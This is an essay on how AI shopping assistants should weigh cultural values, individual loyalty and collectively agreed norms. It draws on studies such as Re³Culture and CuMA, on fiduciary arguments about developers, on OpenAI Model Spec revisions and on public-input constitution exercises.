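Re³Culture, a dataset built to study such communities, draws on the answers of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about their values. They then chose realistic situations they considered culturally important, ranked the values relevant to each and wrote a response.

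The results give the proposal some support. Substituting one community's answers for another's produced a worse estimate than a small random sample of the right community, even though China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian inheritance. More than 80 percent of the people the researchers surveyed about AI use called cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary", and recommendations were among the areas where they felt the need most. However, the question was easy to say yes to because it didn't mention any drawbacks.

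Other results make a cultural default harder to use. People's questionnaire answers predicted how they would rank their values in a concrete situation only 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The ranking also changed with the topic. Averaged over the four cultures, conformity outweighed independence in questions about law and social justice, but independence had about three times the weight of conformity in personal life choices. An assistant could therefore infer little from the label "collectivist" about which sofa to suggest in a country. Priorities were most alike among people of the same community who were considering the same topic, so a developer would do better to set defaults for wedding gifts in Java or first cars in Seoul than for a culture as a whole.

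### How developers adapt a model

The cheapest method is prompting, in which the deployer adds a sentence about the shopper or her country to the model's instructions. With retrieval, the system first looks up relevant material, such as a description of local customs or answers from similar people, and adds it to the prompt as well. Neither method changes the model itself.

If a developer trains one set of parameters on people with conflicting values, each group's examples pull the parameters in a different direction. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, call the result "mean collapse" because the model settles on an average that may represent nobody. Their system, CuMA (Cultural Mixture of Adapters), leaves the original model unchanged and adds eight adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. A component called a router activates two of the eight based on the question and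 a profile of the person, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", so examples from people who disagree can train different adapters.

Sun and colleagues tested how well each method predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey, using a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Correct predictions | Distance from the human spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.4% | 0.397 |
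| Prompt describing the person | 37.1% | 0.311 |
| Three retrieved examples from similar people | 27.5% | 0.251 |
| Retraining the whole model | 45.3% | 0.221 |
| CuMA | 50.5% | 0.187 |

Retrieval brought the overall spread of answers closer to the human one but made individual predictions worse, so whether a developer would favor it depends on which kind of pluralism they want. CuMA did best on both measures but still got about half the answers wrong.

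A simpler design can work too. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a model of the same size to answer questions about Chinese, Indonesian and Sri Lankan values. One shared adapter, with a prompt naming the country, averaged 79.6 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for separate adapters for each language. Part of this lead came from extra Sri Lankan training questions, but the shared adapter was ahead before the researchers added them. CuMA's router also lets similar countries share adapters, so the two results don't really conflict. Both suggest that a developer can serve many cultures with one model if the model has some indication of whose values to apply.

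Better methods won't help much if the training data record something other than people's values. Yao and colleagues examined comments in which people explained why they preferred one chatbot reply to another in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4 percent of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. A developer that collects ratings in Jakarta may learn mostly which replies people there found helpful.

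### A worked example with two groups

Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers belong to group X and 40 to group Y, and the assistant can recommend product P or product Q. The table gives the value of each policy to a shopper in each group, out of ten.

| Policy | Group X (60 shoppers) | Group Y (40 shoppers) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P for everyone | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Q for everyone | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Each group's own favourite | 9 | 7 | 8.2 |

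If the assistant must recommend one product to everybody, a majority vote picks P by 60 to 40. Q has the slightly higher average, and it also wins if the aim is to protect whoever does worst, since nobody gets less than 6. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from one of these aims to the other. If $u_i$ is the value to shopper $i$ and there are $n$ shoppers, the score is

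$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the formula is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ grows, low values count for more, until only the lowest matters. At $\alpha = 1$, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and P scores 4.9 while Q still scores 6.4. All of these rules except the vote assume that a 7 means the same to both groups, which may not be true.

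Giving each group its own favourite beats either product, with an average of 8.2, and this is the pluralist's case in miniature. But the assistant has to know who belongs to which group. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability $a$, whichever group the shopper is in. A shopper in X gets 9 if the guess is right and 6 if it is wrong, or $6 + 3a$ on average. A shopper in Y gets 7 or 2, which averages $2 + 5a$. Over everyone, the average is

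$$0.6(6 + 3a) + 0.4(2 + 5a) = 4.4 + 3.8a$$

This passes Q's 6.4 once $a$ exceeds about 0.53, so guesses barely better than a coin toss would justify tailoring.

However, the average doesn't show who gains. Group Y already gets its favourite when the assistant recommends Q to everyone, so tailoring can only hurt it. At $a = 0.53$, shoppers in Y average about 4.6 instead of 7, and all the benefit goes to the majority. Someone who cared most about the worse-off group would want $a$ to be above 0.8, where Y's average passes 6, the lowest value any shopper gets when the assistant recommends Q to everyone. Even then, every misjudged shopper in Y gets a 2.

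Overall accuracy can also mislead. An assistant that assumed every shopper belonged to X would be right 60 percent of the time, which is above the threshold, but it would recommend P to everyone and average 6.2. The formula works only if the guesses are equally accurate for both groups.

The assistant could also ask the shopper. This would secure the full 8.2, so it is worth doing whenever the question inconveniences the average shopper by less than $3.8(1 - a)$ points. At 80 percent accuracy this threshold is 0.76 points, and answering one short question about a sofa would probably bother most people less than that.

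### From different values to different advice

Surveys can show that values differ, but not that advice should differ too. Pluralists sometimes infer the second directly from the first. Johnson and colleagues recall Hume's point that describing what people do doesn't settle what anyone ought to do, and they present their own comparison of cultures as description only.

Relativism does not show that a shopping assistant should follow each shopper's culture. If right and wrong depend on culture, then a rule such as "advise people by their own customs" also holds only in cultures that accept it. Suppose a developer's culture believes in spreading its own way of life. By that culture's standards, the developer does nothing wrong in recommending registries to the whole world, and a relativist has no other standards by which to object.

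Most pluralists in this debate aren't relativists. Johnson and colleagues distinguish pluralism from relativism, which denies that shared standards are possible, and from monism, which holds that there is one ultimate moral truth. They hold that several conflicting values can be legitimate, though some may be more coherent than others or fit a situation better. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) also rejects relativism and uses a moral threshold to exclude unacceptable options, much as the universalist's floor does. *Positive Alignment* would anchor AI systems to values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism, which is a substantive commitment that some traditions reject.

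To make the argument valid, the pluralist has to add a premise:

1. Shoppers in different cultures value different things in a purchase.
2. An adviser ought to judge advice by the values of the person who receives it.
3. So where those values bear on a purchase, advice to shoppers in different cultures ought to differ.

Two arguments support the second line. The argument from respect is that how a woman furnishes her home is hers to decide, so an adviser should work from her idea of a good home. The argument from welfare is that people are usually better off with purchases that suit their values and their neighbours' expectations.

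These defences can lead to different advice. Suppose a man's father has died, and custom calls for a funeral feast that he can't afford. An assistant that respects his wish to honour the custom will explain what the loan would cost and then help him plan the feast. An assistant concerned with his welfare will press him to hold a smaller one if the debt would hurt him more than the embarrassment. The welfare defence also depends on accuracy, as the two-group example showed, because a wrong guess about a shopper's culture can leave her worse off than a bland default. The respect defence has a different weakness, because it is based on respect for the shopper's judgment, and her culture is only evidence of what that judgment might be.

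The other objection to a single default, that it is unfair, also doesn't fully support the pluralist's position. An assistant could spread the burden of explanation equally by questioning every shopper, including those in Ohio.

### When members of a culture disagree

Critics also object that a culture often has no single set of values to follow. Suppose a married woman asks for a washing machine in a town where husbands usually decide on large purchases. An assistant that follows local custom might suggest that she talk to her husband first. But many women in the town may resent the custom, and some couples will have dropped it, so the assistant would be taking one side in a local disagreement and treating it as the view of the whole culture.

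On one of the values questionnaires in Re³Culture, the difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. An assistant may therefore learn nearly as much from a shopper's age or region as from their country. Participants also reported separately what they valued themselves and what they thought their community expected, and the two sets of answers were similar but not identical. Beliefs about what a community expects can lag behind what its members now want, and an assistant that relied on such outdated beliefs would prolong a fading custom.

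The Association for Psychological Science's *Freedom and Choice, Culture and Class* covers a talk by Hazel Markus, a psychologist who wrote about choice with Schwartz. According to the report, many cultures outside the United States don't equate freedom with choice, and most Americans don't equate it with having more choice either.

The pluralist can reply that a single worldwide default leaves out even more disagreement. Knowing a culture well includes knowing what its members argue about. An assistant with that knowledge would take into account that people in the town differ over who should choose a washing machine, and could offer to compare models now or prepare a shortlist for the couple to discuss. This is Overton pluralism applied within one community. If the woman says she is choosing the machine herself, her statement overrides the prior, as Yao and colleagues' condition requires.

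This is a good reply, but it reduces the culture's role to supplying a list of likely answers and a starting point, both of which the shopper can discard. Any starting point also leaves some shoppers having to explain themselves. Under an American default, a woman who wants to choose her own washing machine can just ask for one, while a neighbour who wants her husband's agreement has to mention it. Under a local default, the first woman has to say that she wants to choose for herself, against custom, and she may have more to lose by saying so than her neighbour did, particularly if her husband uses the same phone.

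## The case for loyalty to the individual shopper

Some people disagree with both the universalist and the pluralist, and think an assistant should serve whoever is asking rather than represent any population. A woman who wants to choose her own washing machine wants help getting it, and doesn't much care whether the assistant's default comes from Ohio or from her own town. On this view, the assistant should work for her as a lawyer works for a client. A lawyer in Jakarta knows what Indonesian families usually put in a will, but if her client wants a different will, she writes the one the client wants.

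Fiduciaries, such as lawyers, trustees and physicians, must act in the interest of the person who relies on them. A shop normally has no such duty, so the case for loyalty depends on showing that the company behind an assistant is more like a lawyer than a shop.

### How a developer comes to owe loyalty

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that it is, at least once people have used an assistant for some time. The company owes the duties, since software can't owe anything.

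Lange starts from three features of the relationship between developer and user. The developer has discretionary control over how it trains the assistant, what the assistant remembers and when it speaks up. Users are vulnerable to those decisions because they can't inspect the training or check whom a recommendation benefits. They can leave, but that doesn't undo an influence they never noticed. Users also come to rely on the assistant. After a year it may have a record of a shopper's shoe size, her budget and her son's nut allergy, and she would have to give a rival assistant all of it again.

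These features aren't sufficient, since an employer has discretion over things that matter a great deal to an employee without being her fiduciary. For Lange, a fiduciary must also undertake to act in the other person's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on the undertaking. Trustees give this undertaking when they take on the role. In other relationships the facts imply one, and Lange includes assistants among these. The developer gives its undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user and invites her to depend on it. Denying this commitment in the terms of service typically doesn't cancel it.

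An undertaking is stronger if the developer built the assistant for sensitive advice and repeated use, and if it invites people to disclose a lot. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant easily qualifies if someone has used it for months and given it many personal details, but a chatbot that a shopper uses once to find a phone charger probably doesn't. When one firm trains the model and another offers it to shoppers, each owes the duties that go with what it controls.

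A sceptic should question whether an assistant's attentiveness implies a promise to serve the shopper. Human sales staff are attentive too, and customers don't take that as a promise to recommend a competitor. But customers can see whose shop they are in. An assistant that offers to help with anything, under its own name, gives them much less reason to suspect that it is selling. The argument is therefore strongest for general assistants and weakest for a chatbot with a retailer's logo.

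### The four duties in a shop

Loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the user's. It rules out design choices that benefit the developer by making the user worse off, but Lange does not think it rules out making a profit.

The duty of care includes a duty to investigate. Some shoppers might buy a little more on credit each month, with every purchase looking reasonable at the time. Only the developer can notice this pattern, because it can see many conversations together. Lange argues that a developer that could have looked and didn't has breached the duty, regardless of what it would have done with the findings. Lange concedes that a company must watch its users more closely to be able to detect such patterns.

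Candour requires the developer to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, at the start and whenever something important changes. If an assistant begins to earn commission in its second year, the developer should tell users then. Good faith governs the developer's reasons for changing the assistant. If an assistant has learned to look for second-hand furniture first, an update that drops this habit because new furniture earns the company more would defeat the user's reasonable expectations, even if the company announced it.

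### Why a conflict is a breach without harm

A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has breached her duty even if the venture does well. Lange applies the same rule to developers, who are at fault if they made a decision on the wrong basis, even if the result is good.

This can seem harsh when the shopper is happy with her sofa, but a rule that required proof of harm would protect almost nobody. She never sees the sofa that an adviser without a conflict of interest would have picked, so she could hardly ever prove that the recommendation left her worse off.

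Developers can still measure how well an assistant is doing. Lange finds no conflict in feedback that tracks whether users benefited. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute. Relying on them is at first a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal when the developer knows the scores are misleading and doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or income, such as the conversion rate Mastercard reported for its shopping assistant, create the conflict directly.

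Fiduciary law offers three remedies, in order. The developer must eliminate a conflict if possible. Otherwise, it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who shape the advice, recording the reasons for each decision, and letting outsiders review the training. If that fails too, the developer must stop the conflicted activity. Lange expects neutralising to be harder here than in finance, where an adviser's commission is distinct from her advice. An assistant may learn to raise the same metric that earns the company money.

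### What a loyal assistant would do differently

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Companies design assistants to seem like understanding, well-informed advisers, and in Erickson's view a company that does this takes on an adviser's responsibilities. The paper is a short provocation with no experiments, but it is more specific than Lange about what users would see.

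The assistant would disclose conflicts of interest, perhaps in a line at the top of the reply. Erickson's test is whether a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised by its owners, its funding or its political incentives. An assistant whose platform had taken money from payday lenders would have to say so to someone asking about a small-business loan. If the conflict were serious enough, the assistant might decline to answer and explain why.

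Lange is more doubtful that disclosure solves the problem, because a conflict of interest built into the training is still there after the user has read about it. A shopper who reads "we earn money from some of these shops" knows to be careful, but she still doesn't know which recommendation to distrust.

On privacy, Erickson suggests that the assistant ask about the shopper's preferences at the start of a conversation, explain that sharing less means less personalisation, and never sell or share what she tells it in ways that harm her. It should also be willing to challenge her gently. If she asks for the best vape, it would answer and warn her about the risks, because a fiduciary is an adviser and should not act as a moral authority.

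Erickson also says a loyal assistant might interpret its duties differently in India, Germany, Nigeria and the United States, because culture partly shapes what counts as a person's best interest. Erickson leaves open how to reconcile those interpretations with universal human rights. Giving culture this role is a large concession, because if the assistant needs to know a client's culture to know her interests, serving only the individual still requires representing populations accurately.

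### Intent, memory and norms in OpenAI's new Model Spec

OpenAI's revision of 29 October 2026 moves its Model Spec some way towards the individual. According to Newsroom America, the document's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the text.

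OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new part on context and memory. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new text with the August 2026 version, explains that the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users needn't repeat them. The model must also keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. For example, a shopper who once said "no leather" has given an instruction, whereas buying three canvas bags only hints at a preference.

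In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who had asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it straight away and flatly refusing as violations, because the first ignores the earlier request and the second gives that request too much weight. In the right reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. This one at least involves a real conflict between two things the same person wants.

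Under the revised Spec, the model should also follow the situation's social and professional norms and consider people other than the user whom its work affects. When those norms allow several reasonable options that the user would probably want to compare, the model should briefly explain the tradeoffs. This gives the engineer's relatives some standing when she asks about a wedding gift, but that standing is limited. 日本時事新聞 reports that side effects that harm others beyond what social norms accept require explicit and specific permission, but that OpenAI has moved this rule from the level nobody can override to one that users can override.

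OpenAI's models also serve the businesses that build on them, and those businesses outrank users. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. In an example from the October 2025 version, a store instructs the model not to bring up other stores and to steer customers who ask about them towards its own products. OpenAI counts a reply that does this as correct, though a personal shopper who behaved that way would be working for the store.

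That earlier version did contain one rule much like Lange's duty of loyalty. It forbade the model to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers" as a goal. If a user on the free plan was short of money and needed only light help, the model was supposed to say that the free plan might be enough. The rule did not mention revenue for shops.

It isn't certain that the rule survived the October 2026 revision. Newsroom America, Constantin and 日本時事新聞 each describe what OpenAI added, moved and removed, and none of them mentions revenue. Dropping such a promise would have been news, which suggests that OpenAI kept it, but all three could have missed a subtle change of wording. The question matters more now that ChatGPT carries advertisements. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads don't change ChatGPT's answers. In Lange's terms, OpenAI is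 claiming to have neutralised a conflict without eliminating it.

### Shareholders

The best-known attack on this kind of proposal predates today's assistants. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had suggested treating online platforms as "information fiduciaries" towards their users. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and can't also be loyal to users if the company makes its money by exploiting what it knows about them. Lange also reports their worries that nobody could enforce such duties across so many users and that the reassuring label might displace stronger regulation.

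One reply is that the two loyalties needn't have equal rank. Directors owe shareholders a profit made within the law, so a law that put users first would limit what shareholders could expect, as safety law already does for carmakers. Erickson points out that law firms and medical offices could also have called such duties unworkable, yet they manage to fulfill them. The comparison with law firms is limited, though, because most American states stop outside investors from owning law firms, largely to avoid the conflict that Khan and Pozen describe.

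Lange responds by narrowing the argument. It covers long-term use of assistants rather than platforms in general, concerns how companies organise themselves more than what users can sue for, and is meant to complement regulation. This avoids some of the objection by giving up legal force. Without a law behind it, a duty of loyalty is a promise that directors can drop if it becomes expensive.

The cost of loyalty to the shopper depends on how a company makes its money. A company funded by subscriptions loses little by recommending a cheaper kettle, but one funded by commissions might have to close if it followed Lange's last remedy, stopping the conflicted activity. Khan and Pozen's objection is close to decisive against expecting such a company to be loyal voluntarily, but much weaker against requiring loyalty by law.

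### A shopper who has said nothing

Loyalty to the individual also requires information about the individual, which a new user hasn't supplied. Suppose a man in Manila opens an assistant for the first time and types "order me a fridge for under $500". In its October 2025 text, OpenAI told the model to assume that users resemble "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. But reasonable people want different fridges depending on whether they live in a flat for two or a house for seven, so the rule leaves open which population to average over.

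The assistant can ask, and whether it should depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p_0$ be the chance of choosing the wrong fridge without asking, $p_1$ the chance after hearing the answer, $L$ the cost of a wrong fridge to the shopper and $c$ the cost to him of answering. A question is worth asking if

$$(p_0 - p_1)L > c$$

Suppose answering costs him 50 cents' worth of time and annoyance. If the assistant places the order, a wrong fridge costs him $120 in collection fees, spoiled food and a lost morning, whereas a bad suggestion costs him only about a dollar's worth of reading time. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact amounts.

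| Question | Chance of a wrong fridge, before and after | Saving if the assistant orders | Saving if it only suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people will use it? | 30% → 10% | $24.00 | $0.20 |
| Does anyone else need to like it? | 10% → 4% | $7.20 | $0.06 |
| Should the light be at the top or the side? | 4% → 3.9% | $0.12 | less than $0.01 |

Before spending his money, an assistant should ask the first two questions and skip the third. If it is only making a suggestion, it should ask none of them. It can show him a fridge, say that it has assumed a household of two, and let him correct it. This is close to OpenAI's 2025 recommendation to make a safe guess and state the assumption where possible, but to be more cautious before an action that is hard to reverse. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model lists its assumptions about a business trip to London, including non-stop flights and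 a $4,000 limit, and waits for approval before booking.

The calculation is different for the shop that deploys the assistant. If 2 percent of shoppers give up at each question and a sale earns the shop $60, each question costs the shop an average of $1.20. If the shop also charges for returns, it loses nothing when the fridge is wrong. It would then do best to ask no questions, not even the one that saves the man $24. Loyalty to the shopper means that the assistant should use his costs in the calculation and leave out the shop's.

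As with the wedding gift, the assistant still needs a default even if it asks questions, because it must have some idea of how people live in Manila to estimate $p_0$ and to think of the second question. The loyalist can accept this and treat that idea as what Yao and colleagues call a "revisable prior". If the assistant has memory, the prior should matter less each time the shopper comes back. But many people will buy only one fridge in ten years, and for a first purchase the loyalist has to take a starting point from one of the rival views.

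### When a family is buying

The second question in the table is harder. Suppose the man lives with his wife, two children, his parents and his grandmother. His grandmother does the cooking and wants a big freezer, his wife wants low electricity bills, and he wants an ice dispenser. Many households would decide together, and critics say that an assistant loyal only to him has already taken a side by treating whoever holds the phone as the client. Lange's account does work this way, since it covers only the relationship between the developer and a single user and leaves conflicts between users for later work.

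Stanford psychologists have evidence that the idea of a lone user commanding a tool is cultural. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) distinguish an independent model of the self, in which a person stands apart from the surroundings and acts on them, from an interdependent one, in which people and surroundings shape each other. In two surveys, they asked European American, African American and Chinese respondents about their ideal AI. Compared with the European Americans, the Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it, and they were more likely to prefer AI that can influence people. The African American respondents resembled both of the other groups, so the European Americans' preferences shouldn't be taken as those of Americans in general.

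The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it concerns imagined systems rather than purchases. They asked individuals about their own wishes, so the surveys can't show who chooses the fridge. The surveys do count against the assumption that everyone would define a loyal assistant as one that waits for orders and keeps its opinions to itself. They also give a reason to care more about loyalty, since people who welcome an AI's influence have more to lose if it is working for someone else.

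A loyalist will say that the man's goals can include his family. If he wants his grandmother to be happy with the fridge, a faithful assistant prioritizes the freezer and offers him a shortlist to show her. 日本時事新聞 describes a similar default in OpenAI's new text, which encourages users' involvement with the people around them where it fits their aims. This reply works as long as he wants to consult his family. If he would rather avoid the argument and buy a fridge with an ice dispenser without asking them, the loyal assistant helps him do that, and his grandmother, who may never use the assistant herself, has no say. Some family members have always acted without consulting the others, but an assistant makes this easier and gives more influence to whoever is most comfortable typing to it.

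The developer could make the household the client instead. Lawyers do something similar when they draw up wills for a married couple, and they have rules for what happens if the couple fall out. A shared account could collect everyone's requirements and hold each order until the people concerned agreed.

Some people need to buy things without the rest of their household knowing. A woman who plans to leave a violent husband may ask for a suitcase and a second phone. An assistant that served the family would show him the order. One that treated her as its only client would protect her, whichever culture that idea comes from. A shared account would therefore have to give each adult a private way to shop, and the assistant would have to keep what it learned there out of the family's recommendations.

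## The case for rules agreed by the people affected

A few employees of the developer or the deployer currently decide whether a husband may see what his wife orders on a shared account. The arguments so far support different decisions. Contractualists question why these employees should be the ones to choose. They hold that a rule for the assistant is legitimate only if the people who have to live with it could agree to it.

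### Who may decide

Gabriel makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. Even if a developer discovered the true theory of what makes a purchase good, it couldn't prove the theory to a grandmother in Java or an accountant in Ohio, because reasonable people with the same evidence disagree about how to live. If the developer built the theory into an assistant anyway, it would be imposing its view on both of them, even though the view was correct.

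Gabriel therefore follows the political philosopher John Rawls and looks for a fair way for people who will keep disagreeing to choose principles. They only have to agree on how a particular technology should behave, not on how to live. Even a universalist's minimum standards need someone with the right to set them.

Each society could hold its own discussion, but Gabriel doubts that this would be enough. Some oppressive practices have wide local support, and groups whose moral common sense differs come into conflict with one another. In the town where husbands decide on washing machines, a vote might confirm the custom. Gabriel also argued in 2020 that a global technology would be hard to divide into national versions. That argument is weaker now because developers can adapt one model to many countries fairly cheaply.

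### Consensus, ignorance and votes

One way to find fair principles is to look for those that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. A Muslim shopkeeper may condemn false weights because the Quran forbids them, and an economist because they make markets work badly. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest support are rights not to be harmed, which give an assistant little help in deciding which sofa to recommend. Rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

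Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed over what the words meant. Two sellers could both endorse "fairness" while one meant equal treatment in the rankings and the other meant a share of the sales. Companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented.

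Another way is to imagine people choosing rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be. A person who might be the shopper, a weaver or a shareholder in the platform has no reason to favour any of them. Gabriel expects such people to choose safety, probably some human control, and perhaps limits on the gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose. An experiment by Google DeepMind (2023) gives some support for the last of these, as participants who reasoned in this way were more likely to select an AI that helped the most disadvantaged.

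The veil can still lead to different rules, though, depending on how people behind it treat risk. Suppose that ranking products purely by price is worth 9 out of 10 to each of 90 shoppers and 1 to each of 10 small makers. A rule that also gives little-known makers a chance is worth 8 to each shopper and 5 to each maker. The average is 8.2 under the first rule and 7.7 under the second. The economist John Harsanyi, who used the same device, assumed that people would gamble on the higher average, so they would rank by price. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against ending up worst off, so they would choose the rule that gives little-known makers a chance.

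People can also vote. Suppose shoppers, small makers and big brands have equal votes on what an assistant should put at the top of its list:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | Lowest price | Best reviews | Local makers |
| Small makers | Local makers | Lowest price | Best reviews |
| Big brands | Best reviews | Local makers | Lowest price |

Price beats reviews by two groups to one, and reviews beat local makers by the same margin. But local makers beat price, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. A platform that wanted reviews to win would first put price against local makers, then put the winner, local makers, against reviews. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid all such problems while meeting a few mild conditions.

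Gabriel accepts this but still sees a point in voting. A philosopher can show that a principle is justified, but the endorsement of the people concerned makes it binding in a way that the philosopher's argument does not.

### A role with its own norms

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues apply this thinking to assistants. They reject the idea that an assistant's job is to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. People construct their preferences from their values and revise them as circumstances change, so preferences are evidence of what matters to people but a poor final goal. Combining preferences can also hide the views of those with the most at stake. For example, if most raters don't notice a slur, a model trained on their pooled ratings will probably repeat it.

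Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard because the options can't really be compared, it informs the person and leaves the decision to them. It considers the values behind a request, which can matter more than the request itself, and it respects people other than the user. They offer these norms as suggestions because they think society has to settle them collectively.

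They think preferences can be an adequate guide in narrow choices where people readily weigh cost against quality, such as buying groceries, so they don't want everything negotiated. Agreed norms matter more for a wedding gift or a family's fridge, where the purchase affects people who didn't make it.

An agreement could be fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting point, or if, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued, nobody could reasonably reject its terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards Scanlon's standard, which is more demanding. For example, a small maker who depends on one platform might gain something from almost any deal that keeps her listed, but she could still reasonably reject many of those deals.

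If the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using norms the parties would have agreed to, or letting each person use an assistant with different norms where this barely affects other people. The second proposal suits most shopping. The first brings back the original problem, because someone at the company has to imagine what the parties would have agreed to.

### Norms for a shopping adviser

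Suppose a shopper in Jakarta wants batik, a cloth patterned with wax and dye. A family workshop in Pekalongan draws its patterns by hand and sells a few dozen pieces a year. A factory prints similar patterns on cotton for a tenth of the price. A set of norms that all three might accept could include these:

1. Before recommending a gift or something a household will share, ask who else it has to suit.
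2. Judge every seller's goods by the criteria the shopper gave.
3. If the way something is made explains its price, tell the shopper how it is made.
4. Don't exclude a product only because it has few reviews, but tell the shopper that it has few.
5. Give sellers a way to correct false statements about their goods.
6. Keep each adult's purchases private from the rest of the household unless that adult chooses to share them.

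The norm on reviews is a compromise. Shoppers might prefer an assistant that recommended only products with hundreds of reviews, to avoid poor products. The workshop could reasonably reject this, because it would never sell enough cloth to qualify. The workshop might prefer a guaranteed place in every list, but a shopper with little money could reject that, and so could the factory if its cloth was what she had asked for. Telling the shopper that a product has few reviews places very little burden on any of them.

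The factory would probably prefer the assistant to say nothing about printing. That isn't a reasonable objection, because the factory would be asking to profit from the shopper's mistake.

Being affected by a recommendation doesn't give someone a right to a favourable one. A kettle maker that loses a sale to a better kettle has no grounds for complaint if its product was described accurately and judged by the same standards as its rivals. Small local producers also have a claim to be heard when the norms are written, because one platform's ranking can decide whether they stay in business and developers seldom consult them.

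Ziems and colleagues say there is no formula for choosing among the people a system affects indirectly. They suggest looking for those whom designers have left out and those likely to suffer most, now or later, and involving them early. By that test, the weaver should come before the global brand, and the engineer's cousin should be included too, since he or she may have to repay whatever the assistant recommends. But the list could also include couriers and cotton growers, and whoever decides where it ends partly decides the outcome.

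### Asking the public

Developers have started to ask outsiders what models should do. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise in which the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. They aimed for a representative sample by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed statements they judged hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or infeasible, which left 275. From these, they kept the statements with enough support in both opinion groups that software had found among the participants, and merged similar ones.

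Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas, though the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of a bias test, particularly disability and physical appearance. Both models' answers to political surveys were still closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'.

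*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. Requiring support from both groups partly answers this objection, because the larger group couldn't outvote the smaller one, but it doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across both.

In August 2025, OpenAI published an exercise that used public input to revise a document, its Model Spec, rather than train a separate model. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge replies to contentious questions, and compared their judgments with the Model Spec. They mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and put off or declined others.

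### Choosing from a menu

Asking more people doesn't help much if they all choose from the same narrow range of options. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies that ranged from traditional to secular, and from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country. The 21 language models it tested almost always gave secular, self-expressive replies in English, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

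This undermines the usual way of collecting ratings, in which people choose among replies a model has written independently. On average, only 15 percent of such sets of four contained a traditional reply. When the researchers told a single model to write four replies together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. Models trained on these more varied sets also learned the intended values much better. They beat the original model on those values in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons, while models trained on the usual sets did little better than chance. Because an AI judge picked the preferred replies, the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied options, not what any public wants.

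Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

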